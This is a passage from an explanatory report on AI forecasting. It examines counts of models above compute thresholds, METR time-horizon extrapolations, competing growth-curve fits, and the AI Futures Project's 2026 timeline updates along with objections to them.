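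The largest model received between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. Kumar and Manning divided the compute among models of different sizes according to the historical pattern. In that pattern, models within one order of magnitude of the largest used about 90% of the compute, and those in the next order of magnitude down used about 9%. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

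| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

A simplified version of the method explains the pattern. Suppose the largest model uses M FLOP, which is a share L of the year's training compute, and models of up to m FLOP together use a fraction m/M of that compute. The number of models released that year above a threshold c is then about

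(1/L) × ln(M/c)

With L at 16%, near the middle of the assumed range on a log scale, this gives 15 models within one order of magnitude of the largest. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for such models is 14 to 16 every year from 2025 to 2028. The count stays steady because a threshold defined relative to the largest run keeps M/c constant.

If the threshold c is fixed and M grows 4x a year, M/c also grows 4x a year, and each year brings about nine more qualifying models than the year before. In the full forecast, the median number of new models above 10²⁵ FLOP rises similarly, from 22 in 2025 to 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

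A relative threshold also has a weakness, because it depends on one uncertain figure, the size of the largest run. In the simplified version, overestimating that figure threefold would exclude seven of the 15 models.

Kumar and Manning consider their median counts lower bounds because the notability criteria leave out some models, especially small ones. For a fixed compute threshold, this bias should grow over time. In 2023, 10²⁵ FLOP was one-fifth of the compute used in the largest run, and a model trained with that much would almost certainly have been notable. The median forecast is three models above 10²⁸ FLOP by 2028, so a 10²⁵ FLOP model would then use about a thousandth of the compute of the largest. It would cost about $13 million to train at 2025 chip prices, so it would no longer qualify on cost under Epoch AI's current rule once the largest run cost more than $1.3 billion.

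Kumar and Manning's intervals do not include this selection effect. They suggest allowing for it by giving small models a larger share of compute, but had no data to show how much larger. Including the missing models could only raise the counts, but the forecasts could still be too high if total training compute grows more slowly than they assumed.

The intervals contained every observed count for 2020 to 2023, though the assumptions came largely from the same years. Early results since then are mixed. The median forecast was 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, close to Epoch AI's count of 24. By mid-April 2025 the count was about 30, roughly on pace for the forecast of 45 by the end of the year.

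The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP appears to be growing more slowly. Epoch AI's September 2025 table of notable models lists at most four, which is near the bottom of the forecast range for the end of that year. Reaching the median forecast for 2026 would require a large increase. According to Anthropic's disclosure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 will not add to the count, though a count based on earlier outside estimates would probably have included some of them.

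### From a 12-hour time horizon to a working month

The same arithmetic applies to capability. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours. The time horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach a working month of 167 hours, since log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8.

METR estimates that the time horizon of AI models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, with the last two estimates based on its revised task suite. If these rates held, models would reach a one-month horizon in February 2028, June 2027 and January 2027, respectively. These dates show how much the fit window matters, but they are not predictions, because they assume that growth continues unchanged far beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

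The starting point is at least as uncertain as the slope. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The table also includes METR's estimate corrected for errors in task times.

| Starting time horizon | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 33 | 22 | 15 |
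| 7 hours 38 minutes | 29 | 19 | 13 |
| 12 hours | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| 66 hours | 9 | 6 | 4 |

Analysts often start forecasts from the newest record, which can make the predicted dates too early if the record is partly luck. Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the time horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. Starting from GPT-5.2 instead would make the predicted date for a one-month horizon about ten weeks later, assuming horizons double every 131 days. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

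METR has since published longer time horizons. In May, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Faisal's report, its November update put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. At the three rates, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to 33, 55 and 113 hours by the date of that update, so the 40-hour estimate is closest to the slowest projection. Dating the estimate to the model's earlier release would bring it nearer the middle projection, and the new tasks make any comparison rough. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours, they would reach 167 hours in about July 2027.

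Reaching that figure would not mean that AI could do most jobs for a month at a time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to such readings of METR's May result for Claude Mythos Preview because the result covered only software tasks and required only 50% success. He also argued that Mythos was close to the earlier trend on the broader ECI. METR agrees that time horizons do not measure all intellectual work. It expects a similar trend at higher success rates because its 50% and 80% trends are similar, but says it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately.

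### Growth curves that fit equally well

All these projections assume a constant doubling time. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, tested other growth trends with a Bayesian version of a model from educational testing. The model gives each AI system an ability score and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with human completion time but varies between tasks of the same length. Ability can follow any of several curves over time.

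In the post, four curves fitted METR's revised data about equally well but gave very different forecasts, shown here as the average date and the 95% interval.

| Growth in time horizon | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Accelerating, quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
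| Accelerating, power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The post's "month" is probably a calendar month of about 730 hours, because growth at its 4.3-month doubling time would reach 167 hours much earlier. Constant and quadratic growth reach the first threshold ten months apart and the second about two and a half years apart.

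A small amount of curvature is enough to cause such a gap. If an analyst fits a straight line to two years of evenly spaced data that follow a slight upward curve, the curve might be only 0.2 doublings above the line at the end of the data, a difference that scatter between models can easily hide. Four years later, the same curve would be 7.4 doublings above the line, or about 170-fold.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would not fit the earlier trend well. The post's author then refitted all four curves to the longer series, but they again fitted about equally well, so the extra data did not settle the trend's shape. Adding the early models also produced a visible bend that no smooth curve captured well, and the author preferred the recent data.

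METR uses constant exponential growth because an exponential curve fit the data for AI models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It rejected a curve that levels off because growth had not slowed, and when data show no slowdown, small changes in them can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

The post also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The post calculated success on a randomly chosen task of a given length, including unusually difficult ones, instead of a task of typical difficulty. METR and a statistician who works with it replied that METR's curve already reflects much of this variation in difficulty, because METR fits it to results from all the tasks. The statistician's Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

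The statistician suspected that the post had counted errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Even if the post were right, a constant tenfold error would delay a forecast by only 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at its doubling time.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure averages their results by category. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

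The choice of weighting could move the forecast by about a year. At a pace of 65%, the scenario's events would finish in mid-2029. At 84%, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, they would finish in about mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category averages, but later said newer data suggested a pace of about 75%.

The AI Futures Project's next forecast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), relied heavily on the choice of data. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The update used METR's revised task suite, additional models and a shorter doubling time.

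By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had identified two large weaknesses in this method (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). No one knew which time horizon would be enough for an automated coder, or whether any finite one would be. Forecasters also disagreed about how much the trend should accelerate. The group therefore added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

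The November update changed the forecast much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers chose to slow down substantially. At roughly that point, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

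They used several methods, including one based on "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments.

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues in a straight line |
| Extrapolating staff productivity | Mid-2028 | Self-reports are accurate and gains grow exponentially |
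| Extrapolating Anthropic's levels of automation | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own chart of research tasks |
| Extrapolating the productivity gain per ECI point | July or December 2027 | How much AI was already helping a year earlier |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Better software can keep accelerating AI progress by itself |
| The group's full model, filtered | February 2027 (median) | AI had sped up progress 1.7x by November 2026 |

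The 1.7x figure depends most on the choice of data. It combines the twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic with METR's guess that perhaps 80% of that acceleration was due to AI. On a log scale, that gives 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7x. METR's range for the acceleration is 1.3x to 3x, which would put AI's contribution between 1.2x and 2.4x. Using the ratio METR had before it added the newest internal models, instead of its overall judgement, would give about 1.5x.

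The filtered forecast is especially sensitive to this estimate. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched it, and Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they also required a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

Curve shape matters most in the simple extrapolations. A linear fit to research taste gives a forecast of 2027, while an exponential fit to self-reported productivity gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues thought the exponential might put the date too late and the self-reports might overstate productivity, so the two errors could partly cancel.

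The productivity figures also have a selection problem. The Indian Express reports that METR drew on interviews and informal Slack polls in which users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to adopt the model or to answer.

The automation chart and Davidson's model do not depend on which AI systems are included in a capability trend, so they are separate evidence for a date in 2027. However, the chart comes from the same company as METR's data, and Davidson's model assumes the self-accelerating progress that it forecasts.

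### Objections to the November update

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought some forecasters were overreacting and questioned whether a few points on Anthropic's capability chart should have changed their views so much. He thought what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress should have persuaded these forecasters months earlier. He was questioning how much weight to give the new data more than whether AI progress has accelerated.

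AI's share of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam cites an analysis in which economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs but leave AI's contribution open. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but developers can also spend more on staff and experiments. If AI accounted for 40% of a twofold acceleration, its contribution would be 1.3x, compared with 1.7x if it accounted for 80%. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

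Naam also argues that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete at an 80% success rate by more than a factor of 100. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* predicted a gap between benchmarks and real work. If task lengths doubled every 3.6 months, they would make up a constant 100-fold shortfall in about two years, so the objection is more serious if, as Naam believes, the gap is growing. The objection applies most directly to forecasts based on time horizons, such as the group's April update. The November update relies more on Anthropic's capability index, which also favours tasks with easily checked answers.
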